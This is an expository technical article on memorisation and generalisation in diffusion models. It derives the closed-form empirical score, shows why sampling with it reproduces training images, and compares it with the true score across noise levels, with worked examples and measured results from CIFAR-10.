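# Memorisation and generalisation in diffusion models: the empirical score across noise levels

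## How diffusion models learn, and why perfect training would copy

A diffusion model is a generative model, a program that produces new data resembling a collection of examples. Developers use diffusion models to generate images, audio, video and three-dimensional shapes. In training, a computer adds random noise to the examples and adjusts a neural network until it can remove the noise. To generate an image, the computer starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing some of the noise each time, until a clean image remains. Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, describe two lines of work that led to current diffusion models. One began in 2015 with chains of small noising steps and led in 2020 to the denoising diffusion probabilistic model, or DDPM. The other estimated a quantity called the score at many levels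 of noise. In 2021 Yang Song and coauthors showed that both approximate the same continuous process.

A model generalises when it generates new samples that fit the distribution behind its training data, and memorises when it generates near-copies of the training examples. The function that exactly minimises the usual training objective of diffusion models can only memorise.

### Noise, denoiser and score

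Write y for a clean data point, a list of d numbers. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, the format of the much-used CIFAR-10 photograph collection, d is 3,072. Adding noise means forming

x = y + σz,

where z holds d independent draws from a standard normal distribution and σ, the noise level, is the standard deviation of the noise. This notation follows Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, whose model, EDM, became a common test bed. In EDM the noise level runs from 0.002, where the eye cannot detect the noise, to 80, where the noise drowns the image.

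A noisy image does not determine the clean one behind it. Many clean images could have led to the same x, some more plausibly than others. The denoiser returns their average, weighted by plausibility:

D(x; σ) = E[y | x].

The average is also the guess with the smallest expected squared error, so training on squared error pushes a network towards D. At small σ, only images very similar to x are compatible with it, so D is sharp. At large σ, nearly every image is compatible with x, and D is a blur close to the mean of the whole dataset.

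Let p(x; σ) be the probability density of the noisy data. The score is the gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log p(x; σ), an arrow that points towards more probable data. It contains the same information as the denoiser, and the link takes three steps to derive. First, p(x; σ) is an average of Gaussian bells of width σ, one centred on each possible clean point y. Second, differentiating a bell with respect to x multiplies it by (y − x)/σ². Third, the derivative of a logarithm requires division by p(x; σ), and this turns the result into the average of (y − x)/σ² over the clean points that could have produced x. The average of y is D, so

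∇ log p(x; σ) = (D(x; σ) − x)/σ².

The score is the vector from the noisy point to its denoised version, divided by the noise variance. Statisticians call this Tweedie's formula.

For example, suppose the data take only the values −1 and +1, equally often. Then D(x; σ) = tanh(x/σ²). At σ = 5, a noisy value of 3 gives D ≈ 0.12, because the observation hardly favours +1 over −1, and the score points back towards the middle. At σ = 0.5, a noisy value of 0.6 gives D ≈ 0.98, and the score points towards +1.

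### The training loss

Nobody has access to the distribution behind a set of photographs, only to n training points y₁, …, yₙ. The denoising loss at noise level σ is therefore an average over those points:

L(σ) = (1/n) Σᵢ E ‖D_θ(yᵢ + σz; σ) − yᵢ‖².

Here D_θ is the network, θ stands for its adjustable weights, and E averages over the noise z. In practice, each training step draws a training image, a noise level and some noise, runs the network on the noisy image, measures the squared distance between the output and the clean image, and changes θ slightly to reduce that distance. The noise is new each time, so the network hardly ever receives the same input twice, but the clean images always come from the same set of n.

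One network handles every noise level, and the full loss is a weighted average over σ. Karras and colleagues draw ln σ from a normal distribution with mean −1.2 and standard deviation 1.2, so about two thirds of the training uses σ between 0.09 and 1. They chose this range because their plots of loss against σ showed that training had lowered the loss substantially only at intermediate levels. At very low levels the noise is too faint to pick out and hardly matters, and at high levels the best available answer is close to the dataset mean.

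Some networks output the noise z or the score instead of the clean image. Each of these can be computed from the others. For example, the estimated noise is (x − D)/σ. The choice of output doesn't change the best possible D at any noise level, but it does change how heavily each level counts in the loss, because a squared error in the score equals the squared error in D divided by σ⁴.

### Sampling

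Generation starts from a draw of pure noise at the largest σ and lowers σ to zero along an ordinary differential equation (ODE):

dx/dσ = (x − D(x; σ))/σ = −σ ∇ log p(x; σ).

To go from σ to a smaller σ′, the simplest method evaluates D once, treats x − D as the noise, and keeps the fraction σ′/σ of it:

x′ = D + (σ′/σ)(x − D).

Jumping from the largest σ to zero in a single step would return D at that σ, which is only the blurred mean. With many steps, D sharpens as σ falls, and the image takes shape gradually. EDM evaluates its network 35 times to generate each CIFAR-10 image.

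With the ODE, the only randomness is in the starting noise. A sampler based on a stochastic differential equation (SDE) also adds fresh noise along the way and, in Yang Song's version, follows the score twice as strongly to compensate. If the score is exact, both samplers give the same distribution at every noise level. With an imperfect network, their results differ because the fresh noise reduces earlier errors. Karras and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 results with the ODE, but their best results on ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection, with a stochastic sampler.

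### Flow matching and other time variables

In many papers, the process runs over a time t and shrinks the data while adding noise. If the noisy point is ay + bz, dividing by a gives y + (b/a)z, so the noise level is σ = b/a. Theorists often use the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, dX = −X dt + √2 dW, where W is Brownian motion. By time t, it multiplies the data by e^(−t) and adds noise of variance 1 − e^(−2t), so σ² = e^(2t) − 1.

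Flow matching, a newer formulation, also amounts to learning a denoiser. *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching* (Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a straight line from noise z at t = 0 to a clean image y at t = 1, with the point ty + (1 − t)z in between. The network estimates the velocity y − z along this line. Its best estimate at a point x is (E[y | x, t] − x)/(1 − t), where E[y | x, t] is the expected clean image, the same quantity a denoiser estimates. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) accordingly uses "diffusion" for both diffusion models and flow matching.

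| Formulation | Noisy data | Direction of t | Noise level | Time at which σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | y + tz | data to noise | σ = t | t = 1 |
| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck | e^(−t) y + √(1 − e^(−2t)) z | data to noise | σ² = e^(2t) − 1 | t ≈ 0.35 |
| DDPM (ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0) | √ᾱ y + √(1 − ᾱ) z | data to noise | σ² = (1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ | the step where ᾱ = 0.5 |
| Flow matching | ty + (1 − t)z | noise to data | σ = (1 − t)/t | t = 0.5 |

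The usual mistake is to read t in the wrong direction. In flow matching, t = 0.2 means heavy noise (σ = 4) and t = 0.9 means light noise (σ ≈ 0.11), though some papers reverse this convention.

The value of σ also depends on the units of the data. The same picture can be stored with pixel values from 0 to 255 or from −1 to 1, and noise with σ = 0.5 on the second scale has σ ≈ 64 on the first. EDM assumes data with a standard deviation of 0.5. If another paper rescales its data to a standard deviation of 1, its σ = 1 corresponds to σ = 0.5 in EDM. Models such as Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image system, add noise to a compressed representation of the image, so their noise levels have no direct equivalent in pixels.

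### The paradox

A sampler with the exact score of a distribution produces draws from that distribution. The training loss averages over the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n training points probability 1/n. The minimiser of this loss is the empirical score, which is the score of the training set with noise added. It differs from the true score, which is the score of the distribution the training data came from, also with noise added. Sampling with the empirical score therefore returns only training images. The empirical score has an explicit formula, from which the copying follows directly.

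The minimiser also matters in real training. Song and colleagues point out that the loss on the score equals the mean squared distance between the network's score and the empirical score, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the network. Every reduction in the training loss therefore brings the network closer, on average over its noisy training inputs, to a function that copies the training data.

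Unlike a diffusion model, a classifier can fit its training data perfectly and still do well on new inputs, because its loss doesn't determine its outputs on those inputs. The denoising loss determines the minimiser everywhere, since Gaussian noise can in principle move a training point anywhere in space. In *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues conclude from their experiments that memorisation and generalisation are mutually exclusive in diffusion models.

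Yet large trained models mostly produce new images. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained EDM on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, checked 10,000 generated images at a time, and found no copies at any stage of training. When they cut the training set to 1,000 images and trained for ten times the usual number of passes, more than 90% of the generated images were copies. Real networks can therefore come close to the copying solution, but something prevents this when the training set is large. Models trained on large sets can still copy some images, as researchers showed by extracting training images from Stable Diffusion.

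### Counting copies and measuring quality

The count in that experiment uses a test from Yoon and colleagues. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the Euclidean distances from a generated image to its nearest and second-nearest training images. The image counts as a copy if δ₁/δ₂ < 1/3, and the copy rate is the share of generated images that count as copies. Gu and colleagues kept the threshold of 1/3 because it matches human judgement well. A ratio works better than a fixed distance because a picture of a small bird against an empty sky is close to many other pictures of sky without copying any of them.

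Papers define copying differently, so their copy rates are not always comparable. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a looser threshold, under which the second-nearest training image need only be 1.5 times as far from the generated image as the nearest one. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) compares squared distances, so a threshold of 1/3 on ordinary distances is equivalent to 1/9 on its measure.

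The test also misses some copying. If the training set contains the same photograph twice, a near-perfect copy is equally far from both, so the test counts it as new. Pixel distances change completely when an object moves, so the test misses a copyrighted cartoon character in a new position, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes. *Towards Memorization-Free Diffusion Models* (2024) describes Stable Diffusion images that combine foregrounds and backgrounds from training pictures without matching any one of them pixel by pixel. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that the copy rate also doesn't show how many different training images a model reproduces. A low rate doesn't mean the images are good either, since a model that produced only static would score zero.

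For quality, most papers report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. An image classifier called Inception converts each real and each generated image into a list of features, usually 2,048 numbers. One then computes the mean m and covariance matrix C of the features in each set and compares the two:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^(1/2)).

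A lower FID is better, but nothing in the formula penalises copying, and a set of exact copies has almost the same mean and covariance as the originals. Entrants in a large generative-modelling competition exploited this. According to *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021), nearly all the submissions that the organisers removed involved deliberate memorisation of the training set. A model that copies unintentionally can also score better. In the experiments of Gu and colleagues, a model trained on 1,000 images had a copy rate of 92% and an FID of 8.0, while one trained on 2,000 had a copy rate of 61% and a worse FID of 14.4. The comparison is not strict, because each FID used the model's own training images as the reference. But a separate reference set does not solve the problem. Bertrand and colleagues found that a model that copied its 1,000 training images still had a low FID against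 the CIFAR-10 test images, measured using features from a newer network.

FID does respond to copying in some settings. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) tracked a model as it trained on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and measured FID against the full set of training and test images. FID fell until copying began, then slowly rose as the output lost variety. That is a weak signal, and *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) recommends reporting a copy rate alongside any score of this type. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) shows why both are needed. As the training set grows, FID first improves while the models are still copying, because more copies cover more of the distribution. It gets worse just after copying stops, because the new images are blurred, and improves again only with still more data.

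## The empirical score in closed form

The function that minimises the training loss has a simple formula that can be evaluated without a neural network. At any noisy point, its output is a weighted average of the training examples. Deriving the formula requires only Bayes' rule and the fact that the mean minimises expected squared error. Bertrand and colleagues cite five earlier papers that contain it.

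### From the noised training set to the formula

Picking one of the n training points at random and adding noise of standard deviation σ produces a mixture of n equally weighted Gaussian bells, one on each training point. Its density is

p̂(x; σ) = (1/n) Σᵢ (2πσ²)^(−d/2) exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖²/2σ²).

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a noisy point x came from the training point yᵢ. It multiplies the prior probability of yᵢ, which is 1/n, by the height of its bell at x, and divides by the sum of these products over all training points. The factors 1/n and (2πσ²)^(−d/2) are the same for every point and cancel, which leaves the posterior weights:

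wᵢ(x; σ) = exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − yⱼ‖²/2σ²).

The posterior weights are the softmax of −‖x − yᵢ‖²/2σ², which means each of these values is exponentiated and divided by the sum of the exponentials. The weights add up to one and, for a fixed σ, depend only on the distances from x to the training points.

The best output under squared error is the expected clean point, which here is the average of the training points with these weights:

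D̂(x; σ) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x; σ) yᵢ.

This is the empirical denoiser. Subtracting x and dividing by σ², as in Tweedie's formula, gives the empirical score:

∇ log p̂(x; σ) = (D̂(x; σ) − x)/σ² = (1/σ²) Σᵢ wᵢ(x; σ)(yᵢ − x).

Each training point pulls x towards itself, with a strength proportional to its weight and its distance.

The derivation chooses the best output separately at every x and σ, so it assumes a function that can take any value anywhere or, as *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) puts it, a sufficiently rich class of functions. For the same reason, every positive weighting of the noise levels in the loss gives the same minimiser, as Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) prove in *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models*.

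Flow matching has the same solution. *How Do Flow Matching Models Memorize and Generalize in Sample Data Subspaces?* (Gao and Li, 2024) applies Bayes' rule to the straight-line path and gets weights that depend on ‖x − tyᵢ‖²/2(1 − t)². Dividing top and bottom by t² gives ‖x/t − yᵢ‖²/2σ² with σ = (1 − t)/t, which is the expression above evaluated at x/t.

### Two training points and a known truth

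Suppose that the true distribution is a standard normal in one dimension, and that the training set consists of two draws from it, −1 and +1. The weight of +1 is proportional to exp(−(x − 1)²/2σ²) and the weight of −1 to exp(−(x + 1)²/2σ²). Expanding the squares leaves a common factor, which cancels, and the two weights are then proportional to exp(x/σ²) and exp(−x/σ²). Averaging −1 and +1 with these weights gives the tanh formula from the earlier example:

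D̂(x; σ) = (exp(x/σ²) − exp(−x/σ²)) / (exp(x/σ²) + exp(−x/σ²)) = tanh(x/σ²).

The true denoiser is a straight line. A noisy value x has variance 1 + σ², of which 1 comes from the data, so the expected clean value is the share x/(1 + σ²). The true score is −x/(1 + σ²). At x = 0.3 the formulas give:

| σ | Weight on +1 | Empirical denoiser | True denoiser | Empirical score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
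| 3 | 0.517 | 0.033 | 0.030 | −0.030 | −0.030 |
| 1 | 0.646 | 0.291 | 0.150 | −0.009 | −0.150 |
| 0.3 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.275 | +7.75 | −0.275 |

At σ = 3 the two denoisers differ by about 0.003. At σ = 1 the empirical denoiser's output is almost twice the true denoiser's output, although both scores still point towards zero. At σ = 0.3 the true score points left, towards the centre of the normal distribution, while the empirical score points right, towards the training point at +1, and is 28 times as strong.

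The close match at σ = 3 depends on the choice of training points. The points −1 and +1 have mean 0 and variance 1, like the standard normal, and at high noise the denoiser depends almost entirely on the mean and variance. With training points at 0.5 and 1.5, the empirical denoiser would approach 1 at high noise, while the true one would approach 0.

### The limits of large and small noise

If the noisy point is x = y + σz, the exponents of two training points yᵢ and yⱼ differ by z·(yᵢ − yⱼ)/σ, plus terms that shrink like 1/σ². When σ is large compared with the distances between training points, all the exponents are nearly equal, so every weight is close to 1/n and the denoiser returns approximately the mean of the training set. Karras and colleagues computed the exact denoiser for CIFAR-10 and showed its output fading into the dataset mean as the noise grows. In their units, two unrelated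 CIFAR-10 images are typically about 39 apart, so their largest noise level, 80, is large in this sense.

For small σ, compare the nearest training point with any other. If their distances from x are δ₁ and δⱼ, the ratio of their weights is

wⱼ/w₁ = exp(−(δⱼ² − δ₁²)/2σ²).

The ratio goes to zero as σ does, however small the difference in distance. In the two-point example, x = 0.3 is 0.7 from +1 and 1.3 from −1. The ratio of the weight of −1 to that of +1 is about 1/786 at σ = 0.3 and about 10⁻²⁶ at σ = 0.1. As σ goes to zero, the denoiser therefore returns the nearest training point, unless two or more are equally near. The score becomes (y₁ − x)/σ², where y₁ is the nearest training point, and grows without bound as σ falls.

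Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, measured this on real images. They added noise to CIFAR-10 test images, which were not in the training set, and passed them through the exact denoiser for 1,000 training images. Below σ = 0.3, nearly 100% of the outputs counted as copies under the one-third distance test. The ideal denoiser for a small training set therefore handles new images very badly, replacing them with training images even when the noise is light.

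Gao and Li bound how often the weights remain spread out. Let M be the smallest distance between two training points. For a random draw x from the noised training set, the probability that no weight exceeds q is at most

n(n − 1) · (σ/M) · ln(q(n − 1)/(1 − q)) / √(2π).

The bound goes to zero as σ does and doesn't involve the dimension, but the factor n(n − 1) makes it very loose. For 50,000 points and q = 0.99, it falls below 1 only when σ is less than about 10⁻¹⁰ times M. It proves that the weights collapse onto one point as σ goes to zero, but finding the noise level at which this happens in practice takes finer methods.

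### Why sampling ends on training points

The nearest training point can change as x moves, so the small-noise limit alone doesn't show where sampling ends. The shortest proof uses the distribution of all trajectories. Because the empirical score is the exact score of the noised training set, samples at noise level σ follow a mixture of n Gaussians with standard deviation σ, centred on the training points. As σ falls to zero, this mixture shrinks to the training points themselves, each with probability 1/n. This holds for both the ODE and the SDE sampler, but it shows little about how any single trajectory reaches a training point.

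Under the true score, the ODE has the solution x(σ) ∝ √(1 + σ²), so a trajectory that starts from 40 at σ = 80 ends at 0.5, and different starting values end at different places. Under the empirical score of the two training points, +1 and −1, x = 0 is a solution. Trajectories of an ODE can't cross, so those that start positive end at +1, those that start negative end at −1, and none can end at 0.5.

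*Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (2023) studies the same pair of points and describes the choice between them as a split. At high noise, the only resting point is the origin. In the σ notation, resting points are solutions of x = tanh(x/σ²). The split comes at σ = 1, below which the origin is unstable and two new resting points move apart towards the data. They are at about ±0.70 when σ = 0.9 and ±0.96 when σ = 0.7.

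Baptista and colleagues extend the analysis of single trajectories to any finite set of distinct training points in any dimension. With s = −ln σ as the clock, the sampling ODE becomes

dx/ds = D̂(x; σ) − x,

so x always moves towards the current weighted average of the training points. Sampling to σ = 0 takes infinitely long on this clock. The proof divides space into Voronoi cells, where the cell of a training point contains everything nearer to it than to any other training point, and has four steps:

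1. The weighted average can never lie farther from the origin than the farthest training point, so the trajectory stays bounded.
2. Consider the part of a cell where the squared distance to its own training point is smaller than to any other by at least some margin m². There, the weight of that training point is at least 1/(1 + (n − 1) exp(−m²/2σ²)), which approaches 1 as σ falls.
3. Once σ is small enough, the direction of motion on the edge of this region points inwards, so a trajectory inside can't leave.
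4. From then on the equation is nearly dx/ds = yᵢ − x, whose solution approaches yᵢ like e^(−s). Since e^(−s) = σ, the distance to the training point shrinks in proportion to the noise level.

In a simulation with 20 training points in the plane, 30 trajectories with random starts all converged at this rate.

Gao and Li had earlier given a different proof for flow matching, under four conditions: the starting noise is standard normal, the training points have equal weight, the path is a straight line, and the velocity field is exact. They treat the weighted average as a known input and solve the remaining linear equation. In terms of σ, the solution is

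x(σ) = (σ/σ_max) x_start + ∫ (σ/u²) D̂(x(u); u) du,

with the integral running from σ to σ_max. The starting noise has the factor σ/σ_max, which goes to zero. The rest is an average of all the denoiser's outputs so far, with most of the weight on the latest ones. In the limit, the endpoint must equal the denoiser's own output at that endpoint. The denoiser there returns the nearest training point, so the endpoint is a training point unless there is a tie.

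Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Flow Matching ODE Dynamics via Data Geometry and Denoisers*, point out that this proof tacitly assumes that the trajectory converges, and they prove that it does for almost every starting point. Pidstrigach (2022), in *Score-Based Generative Models Detect Manifolds*, had already found conditions under which a sampler returns points from a given set, and observed that these conditions describe memorisation when the set is the training data.

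Ties do occur in the two-point example, where a start at exactly zero stays at zero. In the plane, with training points at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), every start on the vertical axis moves straight to the origin, which is not a training point. Gao and Li's theorem therefore allows a finite set of exceptional endpoints, which they say random noise has zero probability of reaching. Baptista and colleagues prove that every trajectory ends either on a training point or on a boundary between cells, but only conjecture that the second case has probability zero.

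The conjecture follows from their theorem together with the mixture argument. A trajectory that settles on a boundary stays at least a fixed distance from every training point once σ is small. Under the Gaussian mixture, the probability of being that far from every training point goes to zero with σ, so such trajectories have probability zero. Starting from a plain Gaussian instead of the exact mixture changes how often trajectories end at each training point, but any set of starting points with probability zero under the mixture also has probability zero under the Gaussian.

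Wan and colleagues show that a trajectory heads first for the mean of the data, then for a local cluster, and finally for a single training point. Where the trajectory starts determines which training point it reaches. *First-Order Stationarity of Reverse Diffusions* (2026) illustrates this with an experiment that used the exact empirical score of 28,000 face photographs from CelebA-HQ. Each evaluation of that score is one matrix product with the whole dataset. Every trajectory ended at a training image, and shifting the mean of the starting noise could change only which training images appeared.

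### Stopping at a small positive noise level

Practical samplers often stop at a positive noise level σ_min, because the score grows without limit as σ approaches zero. The samples then follow the Gaussian mixture at that level, so each one is a training point plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ_min.

At EDM's smallest noise level, 0.002, the result is about σ_min√d ≈ 0.11 away from a CIFAR-10 training image, while unrelated images are about 39 apart. Stopping earlier leaves more noise but adds no new content. In the two-point example, stopping at σ = 0.3 gives values scattered around −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Sampling with the true score and stopping at the same level would give a single broad bell curve around zero.

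Li, Chen and Li (2024), in *A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model*, prove a version of this for the SDE sampler, including the small error from starting with pure Gaussian noise. Their samples from the empirical score of CIFAR-10 are training images with a little noise on top. They call this "Gaussian blurring", although it adds noise to the pixels rather than smoothing them.

### An accurate score can still give a model that copies

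Li and colleagues use the same result to question whether theorists should take an accurate score as evidence of a good generative model. A standard convergence theorem bounds the error in the generated distribution using the squared error of the learned score, averaged over noise levels and over noisy draws from the true distribution. If this average is at most ε², and sampling starts from enough noise, the distribution of the generated samples is within a constant times ε of the true distribution at the stopping noise level. The distance here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

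Their counterexample is the empirical score. The true score is a ratio of two integrals over the true distribution, and the empirical score replaces both integrals with averages over n random draws. By the law of large numbers, the averages approach the integrals as n grows. At a fixed lowest noise level, the expected squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, and an experiment with a two-dimensional Gaussian confirmed this rate. With enough data, the empirical score therefore meets the condition of the convergence theorem, and its samples follow a distribution close to the true one, even though each sample is a training point plus noise.

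The two statements are compatible because a distance between distributions measures whether the samples have the right frequencies overall, not whether any of them is new. Placing a Gaussian bell on every data point and adding up the bells is a standard way to estimate a density, called kernel density estimation, and it works well with enough data. But drawing a sample from the estimate means picking an existing data point and adding noise to it. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional Gaussian, stopping at σ ≈ 0.14. Samples from the empirical score cluster tightly around the training points, while those from the true score spread out like fresh draws.

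The amount of data that the theorem asks for limits what the example implies about real models. For Gaussian data with a standard deviation of about 1 in each dimension, a sufficient number of training points, when σ_min is small, is of the order of

n ≈ d / (η ε² σ_min^(d+4)),

where η is the accepted probability of failure. With d = 3,072 and σ_min = 0.1, the power of σ_min alone contributes a factor of 10³⁰⁷⁶. For data confined to a ball, the sufficient number grows exponentially in d/σ_min². These are upper bounds, so less data might do, but no image collection comes anywhere near them.

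An accurate score is also hard to reconcile with obvious copying. If a single training point has nearly all the weight, the denoiser returns that point, while the true denoiser would return an average over many possible images, so the score is wrong, as in the last row of the table. An accurate score at σ_min requires many training points with comparable weights around a typical noisy point. A generated sample then usually has many training points at similar distances, so the copy test would not flag it. The counterexample shows that a small average score error can't guarantee originality, but where that error is small, the "copies" are hard to tell from new samples.

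## The gap between the empirical and the true score at each noise level

Both scores have the form (D − x)/σ², so x cancels in their difference:

∇ log p̂(x; σ) − ∇ log p(x; σ) = (D̂(x; σ) − D(x; σ))/σ².

The gap between the scores is the gap between the denoisers divided by the noise variance. Because D is the conditional mean of the clean image given x, its error is uncorrelated with every function of x. The expected squared error of D̂ on noisy versions of new images therefore exceeds the lowest possible error by exactly the average of ‖D̂ − D‖².

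Dodson and colleagues measured the squared error of the exact denoiser for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. At large σ, the error was about the same on training and test images. At intermediate σ, the training error fell to nearly zero, while the test error was large.

### Large noise: two nearly identical Gaussian scores

Let μ be the mean of the training set and C its covariance matrix. Measuring positions from μ and dropping common factors turns the posterior weights into

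wᵢ ∝ exp((x − μ)·(yᵢ − μ)/σ² − ‖yᵢ − μ‖²/2σ²).

Write tr C for the total variance, the sum of the variances of all pixels. At a typical noisy point, the first term in the exponent has a size of about √(tr C)/σ and the second about tr C/2σ². If σ is much larger than √(tr C), both are small and the first dominates. The approximation exp(u) ≈ 1 + u then gives

wᵢ ≈ (1/n)(1 + (x − μ)·(yᵢ − μ)/σ²).

Averaging the training points with these weights gives the mean plus a term containing the covariance:

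D̂(x; σ) ≈ μ + C(x − μ)/σ².

The exact denoiser for a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is μ + C(C + σ²I)⁻¹(x − μ), which agrees to this order. Along a principal direction in which the data have variance λ, this denoiser keeps the fraction λ/(λ + σ²) of the deviation from the mean. This argument comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (Wang and Vastola, 2024), which develops the earlier *The Hidden Linear Structure in Score-Based Models and its Application* (2023).

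The expansion also holds for the true distribution, with expectations in place of averages. At large noise, the two scores therefore differ mainly through the errors in the sample's mean and covariance. Dodson and colleagues prove a related limit for any data inside a ball. At points in the ball, the denoiser differs from the Gaussian one by at most a constant times 1/(1 + σ)². This bound is weak on its own, because the linear term at those points also shrinks like 1/σ². But typical noisy inputs lie much farther out, where x − μ is about σz, so the linear term is of order 1/σ and larger than the remainder.

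In EDM's units, CIFAR-10 has a total variance tr C of about 3,072 × 0.25 = 768, so √(tr C) ≈ 28. Sampling starts at σ = 80, well above √(tr C). The expected squared error of the sample mean is tr C/n, or about 0.015 for 50,000 images. The sample mean is therefore about 0.12 from the true mean, while two unrelated images are about 39 apart. Errors in the covariance add roughly (tr C)²/(nσ²) to the denoiser's squared error, or only about 0.002 at σ = 80. Even with 1,000 images, the sample mean is off by only about 0.9.

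*A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) studies how errors in the sample covariance affect the best linear denoiser. According to Mirafzali and Marinescu's summary, the sample covariance acts on average like the true covariance at a higher noise level. The denoiser therefore pulls points too strongly towards the mean, especially along directions of low variance. This happens because the factor λ/(λ + σ²) is concave in the variance λ, so overestimating λ raises the factor less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. The distortion is greatest at low noise and when d is large compared with n.

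The condition σ ≫ √(tr C) is sufficient but not necessary, and Wang and Vastola note that smooth or low-rank data can stay close to the Gaussian form at lower noise. Li, Dai and Qu (2024) compare trained networks with the same linear denoiser in *Understanding Generalizability of Diffusion Models Requires Rethinking the Hidden Gaussian Structure*. According to Mirafzali and Marinescu, they find that networks that generalise come close to this denoiser. Smoothness does not prevent a gap between the exact empirical and true scores at low noise, as the example of two draws from a standard normal shows.

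### Small noise: an inward pull at every training point

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, write the empirical score as the true score plus a residual that depends on which training points were drawn. When the noise is so low that the Gaussians around different training points hardly overlap, the empirical score near yᵢ is (yᵢ − x)/σ². If the true distribution has a smooth density, its score stays bounded as σ falls, so the residual is also close to (yᵢ − x)/σ².

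This residual is zero at the training point and points towards it from every side, with a size proportional to the displacement. Noisy copies of yᵢ are displaced by about σ in each dimension, so the residual there is about 1/σ per dimension. In the two-point example, at σ = 0.1 and x = 1.1, the empirical score is −10 and the true score is −1.09.

Favero and colleagues describe this local structure with functions they call scorelets. For a training point yᵢ and a direction u of length one, the scorelet is

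φ(x) = u·(x − yᵢ) R(‖x − yᵢ‖/σ),

where R is a smooth cutoff that makes the function zero a few noise widths away. Near yᵢ, each component of the inward pull is a scorelet multiplied by about −1/σ². The paper uses scorelets to estimate how long a network must train before it can copy.

For data on a smooth surface of k dimensions, the true score also grows as σ falls. Mirafzali and Marinescu explain that it points back towards the surface, with a size of about √(d − k)/σ. The empirical score has nearly the same component, so the two nearly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. This leaves the pull along the surface towards the training point, which is about √k/σ instead of √d/σ.

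The gap grows faster at new data points. Let y be a new clean point and y₁ its nearest training point. As σ goes to zero, the true denoiser returns nearly y while the empirical one returns y₁, so the scores differ by about (y₁ − y)/σ². In the two-point example, the gap at x = 0.3 rises from 8.0 at σ = 0.3 to 70.3 at σ = 0.1. The gap is therefore smaller when averaged over noisy training points, as in the training loss, than when averaged over noisy draws from the true distribution, as in the convergence theorem behind the counterexample of Li and colleagues.

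### Between the extremes: the variance of a density estimate

At intermediate noise, the gap depends on how well n bells reproduce the density of the noised true distribution. Let K be the height at x of the bell around a randomly drawn training point. The empirical density p̂(x; σ) is the average of n independent draws of K, and its expected value is exactly p(x; σ). Ordinary kernel density estimation also has a bias, because it aims at the density without noise. Here the only error is the variance, which relative to p² is

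Var(p̂)/p² = (1/n)(E[K²]/p² − 1).

At a fixed σ, the error falls as 1/n. The constant depends on how unevenly the bells contribute at x. For standard normal data in d dimensions, and x at the typical distance √(d(1 + σ²)) from the centre, the Gaussian integrals give

Var(p̂)/p² = (1/n)(A^d − 1), with A = √(1 + 1/(σ²(2 + σ²))) · exp(1/(2 + σ²)).

A is close to 1 at large σ and about 1.17/σ at small σ. Because A is raised to the power d, a modest fall in σ can greatly increase the amount of data needed. The table gives the approximate number of training points at which the density estimate has a relative standard deviation of 10%, for data with standard deviation 1.

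| σ | d = 1 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 170 |
| 3 | 10 | 160 | 1.5 million |
| 1 | 61 | 12,000 | 5 × 10²² |
| 0.3 | 310 | 120 million | 6 × 10⁶² |

The score is the gradient of the density divided by the density, so its error comes from the errors in estimating both. *Minimax Optimality of Score-based Diffusion Models* (2024) shows, for a more general kernel estimator, that the mean squared errors of these two estimates account for most of the score error. Once both are small, the squared score error also falls as 1/n.

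Li and colleagues' bound for data in a ball is exponential in d/σ². As σ falls, it grows much faster than the σ^(−d) in the normal example, so it is pessimistic for smooth data.

The 1/n law applies only once n is well above A^d. When n is smaller, a handful of training points usually supplies most of the density at x and so largely determines the empirical score there. In high dimensions, the transition between these two regimes becomes a sharp threshold. Below the threshold, more data help very little unless they include a point close to x.

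Estimating the score of the clean distribution is harder still, because σ must shrink as n grows. Mirafzali and Marinescu report a 2024 result by Wibisono and coauthors that, for well-behaved distributions whose score does not change too abruptly, the best achievable squared error falls as n^(−2/(d+4)), up to logarithmic factors. At that rate, halving the error takes 128 times as much data in 10 dimensions and about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times as much in 100, whereas at a fixed noise level it takes twice as much once the 1/n law applies.

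### Posterior weights on CIFAR-10

The posterior weights show directly how many training images contribute to the exact score. Dodson and colleagues added noise to training images from a subset of 1,000, computed the posterior weights for each noisy image, and averaged the largest weight across the noisy images. This average is low at large σ. As σ falls, it rises steeply over a range of moderate noise levels and reaches 0.95 near σ = 2.25. In this range, the largest weight usually belongs to the training image to which they had added the noise.

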